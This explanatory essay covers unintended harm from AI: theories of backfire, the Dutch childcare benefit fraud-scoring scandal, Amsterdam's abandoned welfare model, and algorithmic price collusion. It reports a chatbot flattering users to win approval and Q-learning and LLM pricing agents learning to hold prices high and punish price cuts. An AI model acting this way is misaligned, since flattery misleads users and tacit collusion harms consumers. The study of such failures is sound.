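# When AI systems backfire: unintended harm and how institutions detect and respond to it

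## What it means for a technology to backfire, and why AI does

A technology backfires when it brings about the opposite of what people wanted from it. Sociologists and historians have written about this for most of a century, using pesticides, burglar alarms and cars as examples, and much of their vocabulary also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems are programs that learn from data how to make predictions, produce text or make decisions. They now help to score benefit claims, set prices, drive cars, read medical images and answer questions from the public. Some have caused harm that nobody wanted, and a few have worked against the purpose that justified them.

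Unintended outcomes come in three kinds. The first is an unexpected benefit, such as the discovery that aspirin, long taken for headaches, can also help prevent heart attacks. The second is a side effect, a harm that occurs alongside the intended result, as when a hay fever tablet stops the sneezing but causes sleepiness. The third is a backfire, an outcome opposite to the intended one, as when a crash diet leaves the dieter heavier than before.

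A technology can both have side effects and backfire. Irrigation brings water to dry fields, but it often brings water-borne disease too, which is a side effect. Over the years it can also leave salt in the soil and shrink the harvests farmers wanted to increase, which is a backfire. People can decide to accept a side effect for the sake of the benefit, but a full backfire leaves no benefit to justify the harm.

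### Merton's five sources

"The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, made unanticipated consequences a topic of systematic study. Merton listed five sources of them. The most obvious is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on an action. Another is error, when people misread a situation even though they may have the knowledge to understand it, often because they assume out of habit that what worked before will work again although circumstances have changed.

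Another source is immediate interest, where people want the immediate result so badly that they do not look hard at later ones. Basic values can have the same effect when a creed requires an act regardless of its consequences. Merton's example was ascetic Protestantism, whose discipline of work and thrift produced wealth that then weakened the asceticism. The last source is the self-defeating prediction, where the forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily more miserable, and Merton thought this prediction had helped to spur the labour organising that kept it from coming true.

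Of the causes Merton listed, only ignorance and error are plainly failures of knowledge. Interest and values lead people to neglect things they could have found out or to set aside things they knew, so a discussion of causes quickly becomes an argument about blame. Merton declined to give a blanket verdict for or against planning. His caution is worth keeping because, as the economist Albert Hirschman later warned, opponents of almost any reform can say that it will backfire.

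### Technologies that bite back

Merton wrote about social action in general. Sixty years later, the American historian Edward Tenner wrote about technology in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). Tenner calls a backfire a "revenge effect", and Merrill (1999), in a review also titled *Why Things Bite Back*, quotes the example that distinguishes it from a side effect. Baldness from a cancer drug is a side effect, whereas a second, equally lethal cancer caused by the drug is a revenge effect. As Merrill explains the term, an effect qualifies even if it cancels only part of the advantage that people expected.

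Burglar alarms in Philadelphia show how a technology can backfire without anything breaking down. Over three years in the early 1990s, automatic alarms sent the police 157,000 calls, of which 3,000, or about 2 per cent, were real. Answering the false calls took the equivalent of 58 full-time officers. Households with alarms gained some security, but the city as a whole may have lost some because those officers were unavailable for other work. Tenner claimed only that the alarms "may have promoted crime elsewhere".

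Tenner sorted revenge effects into five types. Air conditioning cools a building but heats the street outside (rearranging). Office machines meant to save time lead people to do the same tasks more often (repeating). Push-button telephones were quicker to dial than rotary ones, until voice menus and extra dialling codes used up the time saved (recomplicating). Patriot missiles fired at Scuds over Tel Aviv during the Gulf War may have produced more destructive debris than the Scuds alone would have (regenerating). New ring roads fill up with traffic (recongesting).

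The types fit a broader pattern in which people solve an acute problem and acquire a chronic one. The London Review of Books' review of *Why Things Bite Back* gives an example from the late 1970s, when American emergency services drew on the experience of fast medical evacuation in Vietnam and sharply cut the number of people who died of head injuries before reaching hospital. Far more people then survived with severe brain damage and needed daily care. Hardly anyone would call that a failure, but the new problem is spread out and slow, and no single effort will solve it. Harm of this kind is also easy to miss because no crash or explosion draws attention to it.

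Merrill found Tenner's accumulation of cases thoroughly convincing. The London Review of Books was less sure, mainly because the line between side effects and revenge effects depends on how one describes the intention. Better equipment and sports medicine have made some sports duller to watch, but that is a revenge effect only if the improvements were meant to make sport more interesting. Similarly, the Philadelphia alarms worked if they were meant to protect the subscriber's house, but arguably backfired if they were meant to reduce burglary in the city. The objection is a good one. It does not make the distinction useless, but it means nobody can call something a backfire without first establishing whose purpose it defeated.

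### Four ways AI systems go wrong in use

The reviewer also complained that Tenner offered no general mechanism. Pesticides have a clear one, because spraying kills the vulnerable insects while the resistant ones survive and breed, leaving the farmer with pests that the spray cannot kill. Nothing similar happens in a telephone exchange, where no component gains by malfunctioning. An AI system that learns is more like the insects. Training adjusts the system until its outputs score well on some measure, and it keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that defeats the purpose of the training.

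An AI system can backfire when it optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal its makers care about. The proxy usually tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it when the system pushes the proxy hard. For instance, users' approval is a fair proxy for helpfulness until a chatbot earns it by flattery, as ChatGPT did after an update in 2025.

AI systems also encounter conditions unlike those in their training. Good performance on familiar examples is weak evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar ones. A response that is safe in nearly every case can be dangerous in a rare one, as when a robotaxi pulled over after a collision while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it. Merton's error of habit is the same kind of mistake, except that every copy of an AI system may make it at once.

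A third mechanism is that using AI changes how people work. They may check less carefully, practise less or take risks they used to avoid, so that the person and the machine together do worse than you would expect from the machine's test scores. For example, researchers have asked whether doctors who use AI to find polyps (small growths in the bowel) become worse at finding them without it.

Finally, systems interact with each other, and together they may produce a result that none of their owners chose, even when each does exactly what its owner wants. For example, pricing programs that respond to one another's prices can settle at high prices without any instruction to collude. Testing each system separately will not reveal such results.

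### Unintended harm, unforeseen harm and blame

Harm is unintended if nobody aimed to cause it and unforeseen if nobody expected it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Harm can easily be unintended but foreseen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the tobacco industry as an example. The companies set out to sell an enjoyable product, not to cause cancer. They then learned from their own research that it did, and kept selling it for decades while they paid for campaigns of denial.

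*The AI Risk Spectrum* tells a similar story about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. According to the paper, Ford knew of the defect, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept making the car. The story comes from a 1977 exposé, and later writers have disputed how much the calculation influenced Ford's decision, so tobacco is the safer example.

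Blame for a harm depends heavily on what people knew. When people foresee a harm and go ahead anyway, others can ask them to defend that choice. People who did not foresee it may still be at fault if a reasonable check would have revealed it, which is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence. "Nobody could have known" works as an excuse only if no reasonable check would have helped. A harm that was unforeseeable at release becomes a foreseen one after the first credible complaint, and from then on, leaving the system running is a decision about a known risk.

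Moral philosophers generally blame a person for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person meets those conditions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program themselves, whereas a learning system finds its rules through a procedure they wrote, and they may be unable to predict what those rules will do or even to state them afterwards.

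The problem gets worse when the work is divided among several parties. One organisation, the provider, builds an AI system, and another, the deployer, puts it to use. The provider may not know how the deployer uses the system, the deployer may not know how it works, and the employee who acts on its output may have neither the time nor the authority to overrule it. When the system causes harm, each can blame the others with some justification.

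People dispute how wide the gap is. Someone decided to release a system whose behaviour was hard to predict, and someone decided to rely on it, and both were ordinary human decisions made knowing the uncertainty. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe a form of accountability that fits such decisions. It covers effects that nobody could have foreseen in detail but that arose because people favoured one general direction of innovation over others. A company that puts speed of release ahead of testing may be unable to predict which failure will follow, but it can still be held accountable for that priority. Compensation is also separate from blame. The law can make the manufacturer of a defective product pay without proof of fault, so an injured person receives money even if no individual is to blame. So I would not assume that nobody can answer for a harm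 that has no obvious culprit.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why societies so seldom prevent the harm that technologies cause. While a technology is new and easy to change, people rarely know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

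*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) gives the example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change the design of cars or the rules for their use, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everybody knows about the smog, but roads, suburbs, jobs and fuel supply all depend on the car. This mutual dependence makes a mature technology rigid, because people can't change one thing without changing many others.

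Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not help, because the makers of a new technology cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is "highly corrigible" if a mistake would do little damage, and if people could discover the mistake quickly and cheaply and soon undo the damage. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers tend to neglect his other advice, which was to keep several technical options open, choose designs whose performance suffers little from error, and prefer many small units to a few very large ones.

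Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that in the early days nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have priced a system to monitor it either. Mistakes will happen, but they may be too rare or too trivial to justify the expense. Croy concludes that the advice requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge had ruled out, and that in most cases people do have some. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its makers could foresee much more than carmakers could in 1908. This seems right, and it applies to AI too. Nobody can predict every failure of a new system, but a developer who knows the four mechanisms above has a fair idea of where to look.

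Writers on AI policy have found that the dilemma fits AI closely, and several recent works apply it, including *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*.

 

Generative AI, which produces text and images, spread faster than policy could follow, and many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that in high-stakes sectors people may recognise the consequences only after significant harm. It also notes that Collingridge never called the dilemma insurmountable. The dilemma results from human decisions and institutions, and different decisions can ease it.

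Waiting for evidence is riskier when systems are connected. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated share-trading tool. By the time a regulator has full information, losses may have spread from firm to firm and intervention may no longer work, so the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. Human inspectors could not watch every firm that uses such a tool, and the paper suggests that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

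Software is easier to correct than a car in one respect. A provider that runs a system on its own computers can roll it back, replacing the released version with an earlier one, sometimes for every user within days. But a rollback does not refund money that an agency wrongly collected as debt, heal an injury or bring back a skill that people have stopped practising.

### Incidents and hazards

Early correction depends on somebody recording what goes wrong, and for that people need to agree on what counts. The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more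 AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. When a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose, the event is a hazard if a nurse catches the error and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. The system makes the same mistake in both cases, which is a good reason to record hazards too. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal,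 2025) kept both definitions as the basis for a common international reporting format.

These categories do not match backfire exactly. They apply regardless of intention, so deliberate misuse of an AI system that injures someone is as much an incident as an accident is. A system can also defeat its own purpose without causing any of the listed harms, for instance if a tool meant to save time wastes it. Slow harm is harder to classify. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" partly so that many small incidents could add up to a serious one, but somebody still has to notice that the small ones are connected.

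### Five questions for every case

A useful account of an AI failure has to answer five questions.

1. What was the intention? The provider and the deployer may have had different ones, and a system can serve one while it defeats the other.
2. What happened? The answer should cover the people who bore the harm as well as the technical fault.
3. Who noticed, and when? It may have been the company's own staff, a regulator, a journalist or the people harmed, and the delay between the first harm and its discovery often decides how many others suffer it.
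4. Who could stop it? The people who can see a problem and the people who can switch the system off often work for different organisations.
5. Who answered for it? Someone may have explained, paid, resigned or faced a court, and that person was not always the one who made the decision.

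## Scoring benefit claimants for fraud in the Netherlands

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to pick out doubtful applications for childcare benefit before it had paid out much money. Fraud was a political embarrassment that year, after television reports of Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims of how the authority had treated them. The model contributed to this treatment, but less than many accounts suggest.

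The benefit covers part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households received it when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on the scheme in 2020. The tax authority pays a monthly advance based on the parents' estimate of their income and childcare hours, then settles the final amount after the year ends. Parents therefore often have to pay some of it back even though they did nothing wrong.

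### How the model selected applications

The best-known account of the model is Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. It was trained on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores but were not told why the scores were high.

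An inaccurate application is not necessarily fraudulent. A parent may overestimate childcare hours, forget a signature or report a pay rise late. Politicians worried about fraud, but the risk of inaccuracy was a poor proxy for it in a scheme that asks people to predict their own income.

One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to Amnesty research reported by DutchNews.nl (2021). Applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. Dual nationality was a separate matter, though many accounts name it as the factor, including *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind. The tax authority held records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, which did not affect whether they could claim benefits. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the authority should have erased these records in January 2014 but kept using them.

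Deleting the citizenship input would not have made the model neutral, because a postcode or an income can stand in for citizenship. The training data can also be biased. Officials who check one group more often will find more of that group's mistakes, and a model trained on those checks will then give that group even higher risk scores.

### From a small error to a ruinous debt

A high score led only to a check. Under more lenient rules, a wrongly flagged parent would have lost only the time needed to find receipts, but the Dutch authorities read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the parent owing €2,000. If the parent could prove payment of only €1,500, the tax authority reclaimed the whole €10,000 over a €500 shortfall.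 It could do the same for earlier years. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

Officials' own conduct made matters worse. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now in charge of compensation, lists five signs of biased treatment: officials stopped a parent's benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, ran "zero tolerance" investigations, failed to ask for papers they could see were missing, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Officials could do all of this without a computer. In the case that set off the scandal, a fraud team suspected a whole childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to its clients as a group, so no risk score had singled those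 parents out.

Amnesty International's FAQ on its research, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the affair. That seems fair, because the all-or-nothing rule mostly determined how bad the harm was, and the model helped determine who suffered it. The rule would still have ruined parents whom officials picked by hand. A biased model alone would have caused unequal and humiliating checks, but few bankruptcies. Most of the families whom the authority falsely accused had low incomes, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Poorer parents also risked larger debts, since the benefit is higher for people who earn less.

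### How the scandal came to light

Parents noticed the problem first, followed by the people who looked after their children. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, traces the data protection authority's investigation to two complaints. One came from the Eindhoven childminding agency, which discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. The other came from a nursery in Almere after half of its parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them people of foreign origin. Neither organisation could see the model, but both dealt with many parents, so they could compare cases in a way no single parent could.

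Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from the Eindhoven agency, fought their cases for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's handling of the case in 2017. That year Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, warned her superiors in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they did not act on it. From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what they could find, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents from ministers. The people who saw the problem early could not stop it without the agreement of those in charge, who disputed for years that it existed.

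A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. According to Frimpong's summary, the committee concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed parliament for passing the harsh law and the courts for upholding it.

### Who answered for it

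The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority because the state has immunity. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, and in 2022 added €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The finance minister was formally responsible for paying, so the fines moved public money from one part of the state to another.

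Although the model was hard to inspect, people chose the citizenship input, wrote the rule, stopped the payments and ignored the memo, so this case is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Responsibility was spread so widely that hardly anyone faced personal consequences.

Compensation has cost much more than the fines. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the finance ministry had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). This count of parents replaces the committee's estimate of 26,000 families, but it doesn't measure the model's errors, because a parent can qualify without any link to a risk score. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. A quick first test missed about 14,740 of the recognised parents, a third of the total, and only a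 fuller assessment identified them.

Parents with larger losses can claim more. By June 2026 just over 20,000 had done so, and the ministry expected a total of about 26,000. It wants to settle all the claims by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling most of them was closing about 300 a month in September and needed to close at least 675. Parents can demand penalty payments when a decision is late, but in June the Council of State concluded that these no longer push the ministry to decide faster. By October the government was expected to miss its target, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

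NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion. It is hard to believe that the checks ever saved anything close to that, so the fraud policy backfired as a way to protect public money.

The newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal documents, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The ministry had accepted many parents as victims because the authority appeared to have stopped their benefit without first writing to them. But records of such letters existed, and successive state secretaries kept assessors from using them, partly for fear of seeming to mistreat the same people twice. Palmen called the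 report incorrect and incomplete, saying the records prove only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. NRC's figure could still be right even if she is right about the records. Finding the real number would require reassessing every case, which she has ruled out because it would be unworkable and would frighten parents to whom the state had promised certainty.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

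From 2021, the city of Amsterdam tried to show that a fraud model could avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, scored new applications for social assistance, the basic welfare payment that Dutch municipalities run, and flagged those that deserved a closer look. According to the city's entry in the national algorithm register, a member of the enforcement staff then investigated each flagged application, so a score alone did not stop any payment.

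The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see which inputs raised a score. It tested the model for bias and paid for outside review. It also consulted its Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, but the council opposed the project. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects, which even a more accurate model would do.

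Leaving out the sensitive characteristics did not remove the bias. The consultant Mark van Rijmenam recounts in *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more and others less, until the bias had largely disappeared on test data. The city then tried the corrected model on about 1,600 live applications over about three months in 2023 and compared its choices with caseworkers' choices.

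In the pilot, the bias was reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city had hoped for fewer, better-targeted investigations, and it scrapped the project that year after spending about half a million euros. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and *Trouw* later examined the system using data the city disclosed.

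The training data probably explains part of the result. The model was trained on past investigations of people whom caseworkers already found suspicious, but in the pilot it scored everyone who applied. A correction that balances errors in the first population may not balance them in the second. Chance may also have contributed. If a group contains 200 people with sound applications and the model's true rate of wrong flags is 10 per cent, the observed rate in a single pilot could easily fall anywhere between 6 and 14 per cent. A comparison between two groups of that size is even less reliable, so a short pilot can miss a real bias or appear to show one that does not exist.

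### Why a model cannot be equal on every measure

Even with perfect data, the city would have had to decide what equal treatment means. For example, 200 of 1,000 applications in group A might need investigation, compared with 100 of 1,000 in group B. The model could find half of these in each group and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that need investigation | 200 | 100 |
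| Sound applications | 800 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 44% | 64% |

An honest applicant is equally likely to be investigated in either group, so the model is fair by that measure. But flags are less reliable in group B, where nearly two in three are false alarms. If investigators give every flag the same weight, they will put group B through more pointless investigations for each real problem they find.

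Now suppose the developers cut the wrong flags in group B from 90 to 40 without losing any correct ones. Then 44 per cent of flags are wrong in each group. But only 4.4 per cent of honest applicants in group B (40 of 900) now face an investigation, compared with 10 per cent in group A. Honest applicants in group A can fairly complain that they are more than twice as likely to be investigated.

The conflict comes from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group's applications that need investigation, *t* the share of those that the model catches, and *f* the share of sound applications that it wrongly flags. The number of wrong flags for every correct one is then

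*f*(1 − *p*) / (*t* × *p*).

In the table, this is 0.8 for group A and 1.8 for group B. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the model never flags a sound application. In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version of this, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues independently proved a related result. A developer can choose which inequality to accept, but can remove them all only when the groups have the same *p* or the model makes no mistakes.

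The value of *p* is uncertain because officials know it only from earlier investigations. If they have looked harder at one group, its problems will seem more common than they are. A city therefore has to choose a measure on political grounds and then estimate it from data shaped by its own past choices. For a fraud model, the better measure to prioritize is probably the share of honest people who are investigated, since they are harmed despite having done nothing wrong. A department with few investigators, however, has a reason to prioritize the share of flags that are wrong.

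### Impact assessments, registers and pilots

In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out what a system is for, whom it might harm and what protects them, before using it. The Dutch government published a questionnaire for assessing algorithms and human rights in 2021. The EU's AI Act will require a similar assessment from public bodies that use high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed this requirement. Assessors who seriously examined the tax authority's model would have found the citizenship input almost at once. They could still have missed the larger danger if they had looked only at the model, because the all-or-nothing rule was in the law and in the recovery department's practices. The most useful question is what happens to a person whom the system wrongly flags. In Amsterdam that person faced an unnecessary investigation, and at the tax authority they could face a debt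 of tens of thousands of euros.

People can learn from a public register that a system exists. Parents in 2014 had no such notice. With it, their lawyers could have asked about the system. But the organisation that runs the system also writes the entry. Amsterdam's entry listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach, and that analysis was done before the pilot revealed the opposite bias. Outsiders need the versions of the algorithm and the data on real applicants to check a claim of fairness, and reporters had to file a public records request to get them. A register would be more useful if it included error rates for each group and the city updated them after every trial.

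Of the three tools, the pilot had the largest effect in Amsterdam. The city had committed to judging afterwards whether the new way of working was better for residents, and it stopped the pilot when the answer was no. A firmer stopping rule would set thresholds in advance, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups and the smallest acceptable improvement over caseworkers. Otherwise, a department that has spent years on a model can always find a measure on which the model did well. Pilots also expose real applicants to the model's errors. Returning to the old method does not guarantee fairness, because caseworkers have their own biases and are seldom examined as closely.

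Some people would not run the pilot at all. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in the Netherlands because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. Amsterdam's experience somewhat supports this position, because a careful, well-funded and well-intentioned attempt did no better than the caseworkers. But Amsterdam's attempt involved one model trained on one small set of past investigations, so it is weak evidence about what other models could do.

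### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

The tax authority stopped using its model in 2019, and most of the repair work came later. Frimpong calls the remains of a withdrawn system "AI debris" and divides them into six kinds. The public may stop trusting the institution, nobody may be responsible for repairing the harm, and staff may have lost the skill to do the work unaided. Old scores may remain in the records, routines may still depend on new ones, and the people the system harmed may still be waiting for a remedy.

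A risk label can stay in a client's file after the scoring system is withdrawn and influence an official who has never heard of the model that produced it. If the file later becomes training data, the label can influence the next model too. Departments also arrange staff and deadlines around a system and keep those arrangements after it is gone. Officials who relied on its output have a reason to keep defending it, because admitting that it was wrong means admitting that their own decisions were wrong too.

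The Dutch evidence is strongest for lost trust and unremedied harm. Repaying a reclaimed benefit does not reverse an eviction or a divorce. Frimpong cites Amnesty's count of more than 1,600 children whom child protection services removed from affected families, though people dispute how many of those removals resulted from the debts. The government had promised to review the files of all the removals, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that parents learned in September 2026 that this would not happen for now. One couple's two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care.

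Frimpong counts the fall of the cabinet as a consequence of algorithmic failure. This overstates the model's role, since the recovery rule alone would have caused most of the damage. The evidence is also thin in his other case, a hiring tool that Amazon dropped after it learned to mark down women. He says that nobody has documented lasting effects on the company's hiring.

His checklist for shutting a system down begins with preserving the scores, the logs and the decisions that followed from them. Later steps include searching other records for contaminated data, keeping a way for people to contest old decisions, and naming an officer responsible for what remains. The Dutch case shows why records matter, because the argument over whether 20,000 parents were really victims depends on old letters and on what the state allowed its assessors to read. In 2026 it emerged that the finance ministry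 had kept a "data vault" of sensitive documents that it had not shared with a parliamentary inquiry. An independent investigation is under way.

An organisation that completes a checklist of this kind collects evidence against itself. Frimpong admits that few will do so voluntarily, and suggests that regulators and large buyers make it a condition of a licence or contract. He would also protect organisations that report their failures in good faith, as aviation does, because otherwise only those with the least to hide would comply.

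## Pricing software that learns to keep prices high

The Dutch tax authority could have found most of the problems with its fraud scoring by examining one model and the rules around it. Pricing software, however, can cause harm through the combined effect of several systems, each of which might pass inspection on its own. Two petrol stations may each buy a program that sets prices to maximise profit, and both may end up charging more, even though the owners have never spoken and nobody told either program to cooperate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

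High prices are usually hard to sustain because each seller can earn more by undercutting the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a simulated market with four sellers. If all four charge about 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each, roughly what every seller earns once all four compete. High prices last only if each seller expects to lose more later from a price cut than it gains now. People usually have to talk to each other to arrange that, and competition authorities look for evidence of those talks.

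### How two programs learned to punish a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Each of two simulated firms had its own program, which used a simple trial-and-error method called Q-learning and started with no knowledge of the market. In each round, the program received as input the prices both firms had charged in the previous round, chose one of 15 prices, and received its firm's profit as a reward.

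The program keeps a table with a score for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations, one for every pair of previous prices (15 × 15). After each round it adjusts the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profits, 0.95 in the main experiment. The last term allows a price that earns little now to score high if it leads to profitable rounds later. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest score.

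To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each of two firms would earn 100 under ordinary competition and 140 if they set prices together like a monopolist, and each actually earns 132. The profit gain is (132 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 32/40, or 0.8. The firms have captured 80 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would bring, although their profit is only 32 per cent above the competitive level.

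The average gain was about 85 per cent in the main case and between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of settings. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

High prices could simply mean that the programs had learned badly. So the researchers waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both continue. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round. The two then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases were back at their original prices after five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the long-run profit of the firm that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Economists call this pattern punishment because of its effect on profits, without implying anything about what goes on inside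 the program.

The most telling evidence came from small price cuts. Both programs responded by cutting further before raising their prices again, which is hard to explain if prices were just returning gradually to a stable level. The gain also shrank when punishment could not work. It fell to 16 per cent when the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that later losses mattered little, and programs with no memory of past prices charged close to the competitive price.

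### From slow learners to language models

With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at five minutes a round. Calvano and colleagues argue that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. Their results suggest that such training helps only partly. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, also describes work in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market.

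Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, largely remove this objection because they can follow a plain instruction from the start. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices in a similar two-firm market and told it to maximise long-run profit. According to Lee, prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. The model could see recent prices and its own short notes from earlier rounds, which often mentioned the risk of a price war. These notes are weak evidence of why it set those prices, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

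The wording of the instruction affected prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares two prompts from this experiment. One stressed long-run profit, and the other added that a lower price can sell more units. Neither mentioned cooperation. Prices were high under both, but much higher under the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. The agents without the extra sentence already understood that lower prices sell more, so it gave no new information. A shop could therefore lead its software to set high prices unintentionally through the wording of its prompt.

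In both experiments every seller used the same kind of program, but real competitors may buy from different suppliers. Lee tested mixed markets with four sellers and cheap models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, those using Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit, those using Gemini 72 per cent, and those using DeepSeek only 24 per cent. Sellers using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that buyers left.

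Mixing different models in one market did not reliably restore competition. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model results predicted, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned the least of the three models that gained from collusion, because its rivals priced a few cents below it and took the sales. A regulator who pursued only the firm that raised the price would miss the firms that profited most. Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned down or off, so stronger models may behave differently.

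### Do the results depend on the algorithm?

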